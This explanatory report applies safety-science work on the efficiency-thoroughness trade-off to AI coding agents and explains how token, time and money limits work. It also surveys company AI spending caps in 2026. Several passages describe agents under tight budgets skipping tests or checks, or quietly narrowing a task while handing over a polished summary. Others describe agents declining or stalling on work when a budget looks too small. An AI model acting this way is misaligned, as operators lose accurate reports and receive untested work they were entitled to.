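# How cost and time limits affect the thoroughness of AI agents

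## Why work under pressure becomes less thorough

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a file search or a program, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. Agents now plan, call tools and edit files across software, data and engineering work, according to *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026). An agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, pays for this work and usually limits the agent's spending, its running time or the amount of text the model may process. The agent uses part of this allowance to produce what the operator asked for, and part to prepare and to check whether the result is right.

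An operator who cuts an agent's allowance needs to know which part of the work will shrink, and accident researchers have studied much the same question in people for decades. Their best-known answer is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, described in *The ETTO Principle* (2009) by Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked on nuclear power, aviation and health care. Time and effort that people put into preparing and checking are not available for getting the work done, and vice versa.

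### What people trade, and why it usually works

*Push and Pull* (2009), AeroSafety World's review of Hollnagel's book, describes his principle that people cut thoroughness when demands for output are high, until they meet their output goals, and cut efficiency when demands for safety are high, until they meet their safety goals.

*Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) defines an efficient activity as one that uses just enough resources to reach its objective, where "enough" means good enough for others to accept. Resources include money, materials and staff, as well as mental effort and fatigue. A thorough person or organisation goes ahead only when confident that the conditions for success exist and that the activity will not cause some unwanted outcome. People may accept work that is incorrect, so an activity can be efficient by this definition and still produce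 a wrong result.

Hollnagel's slide deck *The ETTO Principle* (2013), which shares the book's title, describes the same division as "time to think" and "time to do". Thinking covers recognising the situation, choosing and planning, while doing covers carrying out the plan. If the two together need more time than is available, at least one must be cut short.

The deck gives an example from air traffic control at Frankfurt. A controller who greets an arriving flight and clears it in clipped, non-standard phrases needs about 3.0 seconds, compared with about 4.7 for the standard wording. Each arrival takes around 14 transmissions, and at peak times more than 50 aircraft arrive in an hour, which makes over 700 transmissions. Saving one second on each frees some 11 minutes of that hour. The controllers give up a little precision to gain a lot of capacity, and on almost every day this causes no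 harm.

Hollnagel insists that trade-offs of this kind are normal and necessary, and that hardly anyone investigates them because they nearly always succeed. He illustrates the rare failure with a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb after pushing a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick provided. He had done the job that way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury. By ordinary standards, this was rather good evidence that the shortcut was safe, but he could only have gathered it by taking the shortcut, and each board he cut without injury made the push stick seem more like a waste of time. Hollnagel argues that the trade is never wrong in itself, and that people are told they should have been thorough once hindsight has shown that being efficient was a mistake.

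People usually become less thorough by following rules of thumb rather than by explicitly deciding to. Hollnagel collected a list of these rules, and Hounsgaard's version has seventeen. They include "It looks fine", "It is normally OK, there is no need to check", "It will be checked later by someone else" and "It has been checked earlier by someone else".

Hounsgaard shows several of these on one medical pathway. A general practitioner reads only the headings of CT-scan results, because that normally works and leaves time for other patients. The practitioner assumes that the heading mentions every finding that needs action. But the hospital staff, following their agreed procedure, put only the main finding about the suspected cancer in the heading and leave out incidental ones. Later, physicians at a spine centre look at the referral letter and the patient's age but not at the scan, since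 the hospital and the practitioner have both dealt with it already. An incidental finding could therefore go unread by both the practitioner and the spine centre. Each could give a sensible reason for not reading it, but those reasons depend on assumptions about what others have done.

People sometimes make a check and still miss the problem. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO’s* (2009) retells Hollnagel's story of a vintage sightseeing plane with unreliable fuel gauges, whose crew dipped the tanks by hand before flying. The main tanks normally held most of the fuel, but one day they held only the reserve, which the briefing mentioned without stressing. The pilot asked whether someone had dipped the main tanks. The technician truthfully said yes, but that answer didn't tell the pilot how little fuel was in them. The engines failed soon after take-off, and the crew made an emergency landing.

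### When thoroughness wins

Hollnagel does not think people should simply check more. When thoroughness dominates, too little time may remain for acting, and people absorbed in preparation neglect pending tasks and miss new events. AeroSafety World repeats his comparison with a wild bird, which must lower its head to find food and raise it to watch for predators, and which will starve if it only watches. A radar operator deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile faces a more severe version of this trade-off, since either a wrong identification or a long wait for certainty might be fatal.

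When trade unions "work to rule", staff do exactly what the procedures require, and output falls so far that the tactic counts as a mild strike. This happens partly because there are so many procedures. According to Hollnagel's slides, emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies. An activity needs some minimum of both efficiency and thoroughness, but no one can maximise both at once. In the book, Hollnagel suggests insisting on thoroughness selectively, where work passes from one part of a system to another and that handover is known to be critical.

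There is also more information than anyone can use. People who are short of time cope by skipping some of it, using it more superficially, delaying a response in the hope of a lull, or ignoring whole categories. Work usually becomes less thorough in these ways, and a supervisor who sees only the finished work may not notice any of them.

### Production pressure

Production pressure partly explains why resources keep running short and why thoroughness tends to give way when they do. It is the pressure people feel at work from their organisation's goals for output, speed and low cost. *The impact of emotional contagion on workplace safety* cites several earlier studies in which employees under such pressure became more likely to get round safety rules to meet their targets. At the spine centre, the target was for physicians to assess all referrals on the day they arrived. The pressure can exist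 without direct supervision. In an example from *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, a busy airport that schedules traffic close to capacity needs consistently efficient performance and has little room for disruption.

The standard account of where this leads comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable to staff beyond the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and someone who crosses it may not be able to get back before an accident happens.

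People have considerable freedom inside the space, and they keep trying small variations in how they do things. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They would have no overall direction by themselves, but management pushes the work away from economic failure and towards efficiency, and workers' preference for less effort pushes it away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns push it back, but only while someone keeps them going.

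According to Rasmussen, people don't notice the drift because hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so dropping one has no immediate visible effect. The person who drops it sees only the time saved. The actual safety margin depends on which other layers colleagues elsewhere have already dropped, which that person generally can't see.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which flooded and capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The accident killed 193 people, according to the British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Rasmussen traces it to excess passengers and truck loads, extra equipment that added weight, the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, a changed docking procedure and time pressure from operations management. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, each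 trying to keep local costs down. Rasmussen argues that if an extra precaution had prevented the final trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

The model fits disasters well, partly because Rasmussen studied disasters. His evidence includes court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl, which cannot show how many organisations were under the same pressure but stopped drifting before an accident. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* adds that production and safety compete but are not two ends of one scale, and that some organisations give priority to both. Pressure therefore makes the drift likely but not inevitable. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them learn to handle it, because he expected wide safety margins to wear away if workers could not see them.

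### One coding task, from request to hand-over

To see what an agent might cut under pressure, suppose the operator runs an online shop where customers have found a code that applies its discount twice. The operator asks an agent to fix it.

A language model on its own only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tools, keeps the history and enforces the operator's limits. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and adds the contents to the history for the model to read. Providers count and bill all this text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A check is a step that tests whether the work is right.

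| Step | What happens | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness passes the operator's request to the model, with a list of tools | Request |
| 2 | The agent searches the code for "discount" and reads two files | Preparing |
| 3 | It writes a short test that reproduces the double discount | Preparing |
| 4 | It edits the pricing code | Doing |
| 5 | It runs the new test, which passes | **Check** |
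| 6 | It runs all the shop's tests, and one for refunds fails | **Check** |
| 7 | It edits the refund code | Doing |
| 8 | It runs all the tests again, and they pass | **Check** |
| 9 | It rereads its changes and finds nothing amiss | **Check** |
| 10 | It hands over the code with a summary | Hand-over |

An agent that stopped after step 5 would have fixed the discount and broken the refunds. It would have used fewer tokens, and its summary could read just as well. The refund fault would then be an escaped error, a mistake still in the work when the agent hands it over. Steps 8 and 9 found nothing, so a cost-conscious operator reviewing the record might call them waste. But the agent couldn't have known beforehand that step 6 would catch a real fault and steps 8 and 9 would not, just as the saw operator couldn't know which cuts would need the push stick.

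Pressure can also reduce preparation. Steps 2 and 3 are not checks, but they count as thoroughness in Hollnagel's sense, and without step 3 there would have been no test to run at step 5. More deliberate ways of working also generally use more resources. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes steep increases in token use when agents reason in layers of plans and sub-plans instead of following a single chain of steps.

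A person who reviews the code after the hand-over faces the same trade-off. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Caveat promptor* (2025) discusses how long someone should spend reviewing code that already runs and passes its tests. If reviewing it takes as long as writing it would have, there was no point in using the agent. Reviewers therefore learn where faults tend to be and look there, until one turns up somewhere else and management reminds everyone to be careful. The post predicts that such reminders will achieve nothing because the incentives haven't changed. Assuming that "it will be checked later by someone else" is risky when the reviewer is relying on the tests the agent ran.

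### Can a machine make the trade?

None of this shows that the agent itself is subject to the trade-off, and Hollnagel's book gives a reason to think it isn't. Hollnagel says the trade-off is characteristic of people because they are flexible and intelligent, and of organisations because they are made up of people. He says machines cannot make it unless designers build it in, and that even then their version differs from the human one because it is "algorithmic rather than heuristic".

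Older software illustrates the distinction. A backup program that verifies every tenth file keeps doing so however late it is running. A designer could add a rule that drops to every hundredth file after midnight, and the program would then trade thoroughness for speed, but by a formula that someone chose in advance. A person who decides that a file "looks fine" judges that particular case by rule of thumb. An opinion piece in HindSight (2021), a magazine on air traffic safety, similarly argues that people, unlike machines, know what they are doing and can imagine how it may turn out.

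Language-model agents don't fit this division well. In the shop example, nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to run all the tests at step 6 or reread its changes at step 9. The model chose those steps based on what had happened so far, and on another run it might have chosen differently. It had also learned from a great deal of human writing, in which programmers say that something should work now, promise to add tests later and leave difficult cases to a colleague. It may well have picked up Hollnagel's rules of thumb from that writing, along with how to program. If so, it makes a trade-off that no designer specified and that no one can look up as a formula.

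Training seems to be a kind of design, as a defender of Hollnagel could argue, in the sense that developers build in the trade-off when they decide what to reward. This supports only half of Hollnagel's claim, that the machine's trade-off is designed. The other half is that the trade-off is "algorithmic", which is useful only if the designer has a rule for when the agent will check its work, and training doesn't provide one. The model is an algorithm underneath, but an operator can't use that fact to predict when it will skip a test.

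A better objection is that an agent can sound like a person in a hurry without being in one. A tired programmer feels the deadline, but an agent can respond to a limit only if the harness tells it about the limit. A limit that merely cuts the agent off may come without warning, so the kind of limit matters. Running the tests a fourth time doesn't tire the model either. Rasmussen's workload boundary therefore has no obvious counterpart here, which removes one of the two pressures towards danger. The pressure to save money remains, but it comes from the operator.

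Agents also do not always behave like people. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* describes how many agents, when uncertain, gather as much context as they can and then try to rule out every conceivable risk, even when the task is simple. People drifting towards least effort would not do that. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise their own field for treating people as components of a mechanical system. Applying Hollnagel's principle to agents makes the reverse comparison, which may also be misleading. To find out whether agents drop their checks as people do when the budget tightens, researchers would need to give the same agent the same task with larger and smaller budgets.

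## Choosing what to limit

An operator can limit an agent's tokens, money, time or steps, and these limits don't all have the same effect. The effect depends on who enforces the limit, whether the agent knows about it, and what happens to unfinished work when the budget runs out. Some limits are hard caps, which software outside the model enforces by stopping or pausing the agent. Others are advisory budgets, which the agent knows about and tries to keep to but can overrun. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks and does at each step, but doesn't set a fixed limit.

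| What the operator sets | Who enforces it | Does the agent know? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens in one request | The model's provider | It gets no countdown | The response breaks off mid-stream |
| Tokens for the whole task | The harness, or nobody if the budget is advisory | Yes, if advisory; sometimes otherwise | The harness stops the agent, or the agent winds down |
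| Money | The provider, the harness or a gateway between them | Only if the harness passes it on | The session pauses or stops, or the provider refuses requests |
| Working time | The harness | Only if the harness passes it on | The run stops |
| Turns or tool calls | The provider, the harness or a gateway | Only if the harness passes it on | The agent can make no more calls |
| Reasoning effort | Nobody; the model learned in training to follow it | Yes, with each request | It never runs out |

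### Limits that software enforces

The cap on output tokens (`max_tokens` for Anthropic, `max_output_tokens` for OpenAI) covers a single request, while an agent's task may take dozens. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, calls it a blunt instrument because it truncates a response wherever the model is. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the model's thinking counts towards the cap even when the provider doesn't return the thinking text. So an agent that thinks for a long time can hit the cap before it writes any of its answer.

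Other caps cover more of the work. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a specification for requests to language models, includes a maximum number of tool calls per response. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway, which passes requests from the harness to the model and can cap both the number of model calls and the dollars spent in a session. Docker's *Budget* describes a run that has no caps by default, but an operator can limit its money, tokens or working time, for instance to 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. The run stops at the first cap it crosses and gives a message naming that cap.

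OpenAI also lets customers limit a whole month's spending. OpenAI's *spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which only sends a notification, from a hard limit on an organisation or project. Once spending reaches a hard limit, OpenAI answers further requests with an error, though recorded spending can end slightly above the limit. Because a monthly limit isn't tied to a particular task, an agent may lose access halfway through a small job if other agents in the same project have used up the money.

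OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, can combine a hard cap with warnings. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example configuration in which the agent has 200,000 tokens and gets a reminder every 20,000. Text the model reads counts a tenth as much as text it writes. When the budget runs out, the agent finishes its current response, and the harness then aborts the turn as if the user had stopped it.

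Codex's goal mode ends more gently. It keeps the agent looping until it judges the goal complete or exhausts its tokens (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, describes a prompt that shows the model its elapsed time and the tokens it has used and has left. If the tokens run out first, Codex prompts the model again to wrap up and summarise.

### Anthropic's advisory budget

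Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that relies on the model to pace itself. The operator sets a single token budget for Claude's whole response to a user's message, which covers its thinking, tool calls, tool results and final answer. As Claude works, Anthropic's servers add an updated count of the remaining tokens to the conversation. Claude uses this countdown to prioritize its work and to finish with a summary or progress report instead of breaking off. Developers can set a task budget through Anthropic's API or Google Cloud, but not in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

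The task budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing, so Anthropic recommends setting `max_tokens` as well. The `max_tokens` cap applies to what Claude writes in one request, while the task budget covers the whole loop and includes what Claude reads from its tools. `max_tokens` can therefore be larger than the task budget, as in one of Anthropic's examples, which sets them at 128,000 and 64,000.

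Effort differs from both because it doesn't cap the total number of tokens. It influences how deeply Claude reasons and how much work it does. In the online shop from the earlier example, an agent on low effort might think only briefly about each edit to the pricing code, while an agent on a small task budget might think hard about the first edit and then hand over before it got to the refunds.

Anthropic illustrates the countdown with an example that has a budget of 100,000 tokens. A user asks Claude to audit a code repository for security problems. Claude has one tool, which runs commands, and the task takes three requests.

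| Request | What is new | Tokens counted | Tokens left | Tokens the harness sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude thinks and asks for a scan of the project's dependencies | 5,000 | 95,000 | about 20 |
| 2 | The scan results (2,800), then more thinking and a command to search the code (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 | about 7,800 |
| 3 | The search results (1,200), then Claude's report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 | about 13,000 |

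The harness resends the whole conversation with each request, so it sends the user's message three times and Claude's first reply twice, but the budget counts each of them once. The audit uses 19,000 tokens of the budget, while the harness sends about 20,820.

Those totals are close only because the task is so short. If each of *n* requests adds *k* new tokens, the budget falls by *nk*, but the harness resends about *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With fifty requests of 5,000 new tokens each, the budget falls by 250,000 tokens, while the harness resends about 6.1 million. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) price such text at between a tenth and a fortieth of the normal input price, depending on the model. Even at a tenth, resending 6.1 million tokens costs as much as reading about 610,000 new ones, so a task budget is a rather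 poor guide to the bill.

### How the countdown can go wrong

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* stated that the countdown is shown only to the model. Anthropic's replies to the harness don't include it, so an operator who wants the figure has to reconstruct it. This makes one accounting mistake tempting and hard to spot.

The harness can tell the server how much budget is left by sending a value called `remaining`. It needs to do this after replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, because the server can no longer count the removed text. If the agent had spent 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget on that text, the harness should send 83,000.

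Lowering `remaining` on every request while still sending the full conversation is a mistake. The server already counts the earlier text, so everything the agent has used is subtracted twice. Anthropic warned in June that this makes the countdown fall too fast and Claude wrap up too early.

In the security audit, the harness would send 95,000 with the second request, the server would subtract the first 5,000 again, and the countdown would end at 83,200 instead of 88,200. After the third request it would show 69,200 instead of 81,000. The gap keeps widening, and on a longer task the countdown reaches zero with only half the budget spent. The operator sees only that the agent finished early. The operator also pays more for each request, because changing the value stops Anthropic from reusing the stored text.

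A follow-up message can have a similar effect. If Claude runs out of budget and stops, and the user writes "Continue", a new turn begins with a fresh budget. But as of November 2026, Anthropic still counts the earlier conversation against the new budget for as long as that conversation remains in the history, so Claude may start well below the full amount.

A correct countdown can also cause trouble if the budget is far too small. The June warning gave the example of a coding task of several hours with a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest Anthropic accepts. Claude may decline to start, cut the task down drastically, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advised operators who met unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for any other cause. A cut-down task is easier to miss than a refusal, since an operator who asked for an audit of the whole repository could receive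 a well-written audit that covers only two folders.

### Reasoning effort

Claude models have up to five effort levels, from `low` to `max`. Most default to `high`, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to `medium`. OpenAI offers a similar setting, `reasoning.effort`. Hallie, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, explains that the model receives the level along with the user's prompt, and that Anthropic trained it to behave differently at each level.

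Effort affects Claude's actions as well as its thinking. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one, and acts without first explaining a plan. Hallie says effort also controls how much Claude verifies. She advises choosing a higher level if Claude got something wrong because it skipped a file, didn't run the tests or didn't double-check. Anthropic similarly warns that in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check at `low`, but doesn't say how much more likely.

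Anthropic has deliberately built the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness into its models, but not as the kind of formula Hollnagel expected machines to follow. The company describes its effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and nobody can predict from a setting of "low" which tests an agent will skip.

### A hard cap in dollars

In July 2026, Anthropic demonstrated an enforced spending cap for Managed Agents, a service in which it runs agents for customers. It announced the cap in its release notes on 7 August. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform adds up the cost of the session's model tokens, web searches and running time at public list prices, and compares the total with the cap before each new request to the model. A request that takes the total past the cap still finishes, so a session capped at 50 cents may pause at 53.

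The session then keeps its files and history, and continues automatically once the operator raises or removes the cap. This protects unfinished work better than OpenAI's monthly limit, under which the harness has to handle the refused request. However, the operator can add a cap only when creating the session.

Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrated the cap on an agent told to write a brief about a software market and to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. With the cap set at 10 cents, the session paused after about 14 seconds and 11 tool calls, having cost 12 cents, and the agent had written nothing. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent carried on and finished at $1.83. It wrote the brief only in its last few tool calls, so a cap of $1.50 might well have left the operator without a brief too.

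### What happens without a cap

The best evidence for hard caps is *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents ran over budget. Khan, an independent researcher, searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent-software projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. The other 47 were mostly admissions by maintainers that a budget control was missing or broken, and requests from users for one. A second person classified the entries independently and agreed closely with Khan (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

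Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails, account for 27, and failures to track or show costs for 22. Another 13 came from conversations that grew out of control, 12 from software without proper budget controls, and 11 from agents handing work to other agents. The remaining 25 involve stored data, images or settings that the software silently dropped. These counts are rough because the second person agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of 0.44).

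In the largest loss, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. A Claude Code user lost $235 in four days when the agent repeatedly compressed its own history. In another case, a component that only observed an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

The catalogue doesn't show how common overruns are, as Khan acknowledges, because Khan picked projects partly for showing signs of the problem. In a separate sample of 20 projects chosen by popularity, Khan found likely cases in 12, but nobody double-checked that classification. The catalogue does show that the same failures recur in software that different people wrote independently. Many of these failures also begin in the harness, where an advisory countdown is little help because the model can't stop a loop that the surrounding software is running.

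Capping the number of turns does little to control spending. When Khan ran one of the catalogue's retry loops with a budget of about half a cent, turn limits let spending exceed the budget by up to 1,395 per cent. Turn limits count a long, expensive call the same as a short, cheap one. Tools that added up the cost after each call did better, but still allowed one call too many.

Khan's own tool reserves the worst-case cost before each call, and it never exceeded its cap. But it typically reserves four to six times what the call actually costs, so it refuses work while there is still money left. Given 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents, it completed 22 and refused 18, spending just over 4 cents.

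The catalogue supports having some hard cap but offers little evidence on how tight it should be. People notice overspending because they get an invoice. If a cap cut off an agent's tests and a bug reached customers, somebody would report the bug, but Khan's search for words like "cost" and "budget" would probably have missed that report.

### What each limit does to checks

Agents often check their work late in a task. In the shop example, the agent ran the full tests for the second time and reread its changes just before handing over, so almost anything that ends a task early will cut those steps first. The harm depends largely on whether the operator can tell that they were skipped.

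A pause does the least damage, since the agent can still run its checks if someone raises the cap. An aborted turn leaves the work unfinished, but the harness reports why the turn stopped, and a careful operator will treat the result as untested. A hurried operator may see that the edited code runs and use it anyway.

An agent that can see its remaining budget decides what to leave out. Vaughan (2026) suggests that a model shown that it has 12,000 of its 100,000 tokens left can wrap up "rather than starting another verification cycle". Vaughan considers this an advantage because it stops agents from running on pointlessly, but it also closely resembles what Hollnagel's principle predicts for people who are short of time. This is a commentator's inference, not a measurement, but Anthropic similarly describes Claude as thinking less as its task budget runs down, so a check at the end would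 get less thought even if the agent made it. In Codex's goal mode, a goal counts as achieved only after a completion audit. A run that exhausts its tokens goes to the summary without having passed that audit, although Codex marks it as limited by its budget.

The countdown could also help agents leave enough tokens to check their work. An agent that knows it has 30,000 tokens left can set aside 10,000 for the tests, which it couldn't do if it didn't know the cap. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do this.

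The operator's choice of what to limit also affects how much of the limit each check uses. A test suite that takes twenty minutes and prints one line uses almost no tokens but would break a ten-minute time limit. A suite that finishes in seconds and prints thousands of lines uses little time but many tokens, because the agent has to read the output. Under a limit on tool calls, running either suite counts as one call, the same as an edit, so the agent can save calls by testing once at the end instead of after each change. It then has more changes to search through when a test fails. Rereading text already in the conversation takes no tool calls, so a tight limit on calls may push an agent towards looking over its work when it should be running it.

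Low effort can make an agent skimp on preparation as well as on the final steps of a task. For example, the agent may skip the test that reproduces the fault. Because the run still ends normally, with tokens to spare, the operator would have to read through the agent's record to notice the tests it never ran.

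## Deciding how much agents may spend across a company

In a large company, the engineer who gives an agent a task usually doesn't decide how much the company will pay for it. Managers set a monthly allowance for each person, team or project, and all the tasks that month share it. During 2026 many companies went from encouraging heavy AI use to limiting it, and employees who had hardly needed to think about the cost of a task came under pressure to keep it down.

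### From leaderboards to caps

Early in 2026, some technology companies rewarded employees for using as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he would be alarmed if engineers weren't using tokens worth at least half their salary, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon ranked employees by token use, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026). A leaderboard at Meta covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

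These incentives didn't necessarily make work more thorough. Some Meta employees had agents do hours of pointless research to win titles such as "Token Legend", according to 龙's *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, a Chinese-language summary of research by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

Bills rose quickly because agents call a model many times for each task and providers were moving from flat fees to charging by usage. Fortune (2026) cites a brief by the consultancy Bain that found the cost per token halved in the year from December 2024, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450 per cent. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price makes the bill 2.75 times as large.

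In the best-known case, Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had already spent its AI budget for 2026 (Mills, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, 2026). Most accounts say this took four months, though Mills says it happened in the first quarter. At the start of June, Uber introduced a cap of $1,500 a month. Many reports say the cap covered each employee's total spending, but 江瀚视野 (*四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*, 2026) cites Bloomberg's account that it applied to each coding tool separately. By Bloomberg's account, an engineer who used both Claude Code and Cursor could spend $3,000 a month, but no more than $1,500 on either tool.

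*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 17 June, AT&T was restricting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Meta was limiting what staff spent on Anthropic's models and other AI tools, Walmart was capping use, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Microsoft introduced new limits in August, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026).

Companies were still cutting in October, when Apple reportedly lowered the daily allowance for some engineers to $200. The earlier allowance was $300, according to Blake (2026) in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*. Tilo (2026), in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, writes that Apple plans to go as low as $25 for some teams and that employees who need more will have to ask senior leadership. Tilo cites a Bloomberg report based on people with knowledge of the change.

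The table converts the main reported figures to months of 21 working days, for an employee who uses the whole allowance.

| Company | Reported allowance per employee | Roughly per month |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 |
| Apple, many groups outside engineering | $100 a day | $2,100 |
| Uber, from June | $1,500 a month for each tool | $1,500 for each tool |
| Apple, some teams (planned) | $25 a day | $525 |
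| A leading US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | $250 |
| Accenture, from October | $29 a month from central funds | $29, after which a project pays |

Most employees would never reach Uber's cap, the larger of these limits. It is at least six times the average spending of Claude Code developers, which is $150 to $250 a month according to Anthropic's documentation, as reported by 龙. The defence manufacturer's cap is about equal to that average. Some heavy users there spent their monthly allowance in the first four days, whereas with a daily allowance they could have started again the next morning.

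SemiAnalysis argues that the press exaggerated the crisis and that Meta and Uber had managed their incentives badly. Among customers of Ramp, which handles corporate spending, the top 1 per cent spend about $90,000 per employee a year on AI, but the median customer spends $136. Even so, most of the 50-plus companies SemiAnalysis spoke to had set hard caps, ranging from $250 a month to tens of thousands of dollars.

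### Ways of dividing the money

A flat cap per person is the simplest method. Everyone knows the limit, and one employee's runaway agent can't use up the whole company's budget. dbt Labs, a data-software company, says in its newsletter that learning to build agents includes learning to make them cheap, and that caps help push people to do so. Some managers believe that a generous allowance leads people to automate things they shouldn't, such as writing emails, a view SemiAnalysis calls naive.

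A flat cap treats all heavy spending alike, even though people can spend heavily for very different reasons. The software company Faros AI, which Tilo quotes, lists complex work among them, but also repeated failed attempts and needlessly expensive models.

Many companies vary the allowance by team or job. The argument is that some jobs gain much more from AI than others. One cybersecurity company in the SemiAnalysis research gives junior staff $800 a month and senior staff between $1,600 and $4,000, with data scientists getting the most. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes leaked audio from Accenture that identifies people turning PDFs into presentation slides as a big source of token use. Accenture wanted to limit such tasks while keeping its engineers well supplied with tokens, according to ITPro.

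Other companies charge AI costs to the project that benefits. One of the three largest US airlines includes tokens in each project's financial plan. If a project is expected to bring in $10 million, the finance team might approve a total budget of $1 million and let the project team decide how much of it to spend on tokens. People who know what a mistake would cost can then decide whether checking the work is worth the money, although the same budget has to cover salaries and the project's other expenses.

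Accenture combines central and project funding. Cox reported in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (2026) that since 1 October the company has paid centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person a month. Employees on the general plan who need more must find a project to charge. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. A premium plan includes $250 of use a week, but one employee who wanted to upgrade found the option blocked.

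Accenture denies that the $29 is a cap. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, quotes its statement to Forbes that reports of a "firm limit" on access are incorrect and that the figure "was used to demonstrate one part of the funding approach". The denial is compatible with the leaked announcement, since employees can spend more if a project pays. But for an employee whose project manager refuses, the $29 would work much like a cap.

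Routing software saves money without necessarily reducing how much employees use AI, by sending easy requests to cheap models and keeping expensive models for hard ones. Accenture built a router called the AI Token Navigator, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that one of the firm's internal platforms was processing about 8.7 trillion tokens a week. According to Blake, AT&T cut the cost of coding and other advanced tasks by up to 56 per cent, with a reported 2 per cent drop in quality. Blake doesn't explain how AT&T measured quality, so the drop could mean slightly clumsier prose or two more broken programs in every hundred.

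Databricks, a data and AI company, does not cap its engineers' AI spending. Its engineering head, Nikita Shamgunov, said in June that this is why tokenmaxxing still exists there, according to a report in The Information cited by 张 in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*. The argument for this policy is that if a company trusts its employees to use AI well, a cap could lose it more in productivity than it saves on tokens. Databricks also sells software that helps other companies cap their employees' AI spending.

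A company can also study its heaviest spenders before deciding whether to stop them. VentureBeat reported on 24 November 2026 that Snowflake, another data company, studies its overspenders. Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, wants to reserve heavy use for its most efficient engineers, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. Both approaches allow expensive work that is worth the money, but they could still discourage checks if the company judges efficiency by output per token and ignores uncaught errors.

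By August, Uber had moved to a mix of these methods. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes spending tiers that Uber uses "to avoid imposing strict caps". Engineers see the running cost of a session in their terminal, get alerts at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of their expected spending, and need a manager's approval to move up a tier. One tier covers all the interactive tools, whereas the June rule gave each tool its own allowance. Tilo still listed the $1,500 cap in November, so Uber may have built that figure into its tiers.

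### From the monthly cap to a single task

Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, breaks the company's AI bill into six factors:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A session is a piece of work with an agent, a turn begins when someone sends the agent a message, and a request is one call to the model. Uber wants the first two factors to grow. If the number of sessions doubles and the total cost has to stay the same, the average session must cost half as much, and the savings have to come from the other four factors.

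Medisetty describes the three middle factors as "the work the agent does on its own behalf", beyond what the engineer requested. Uber's examples are mostly waste. For instance, agents with over 100 tools installed included 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions in every request, whether or not they used those tools. But the engineer may also not have asked the agent to rerun tests or reread a file, so pressure to reduce these factors could also reduce checks.

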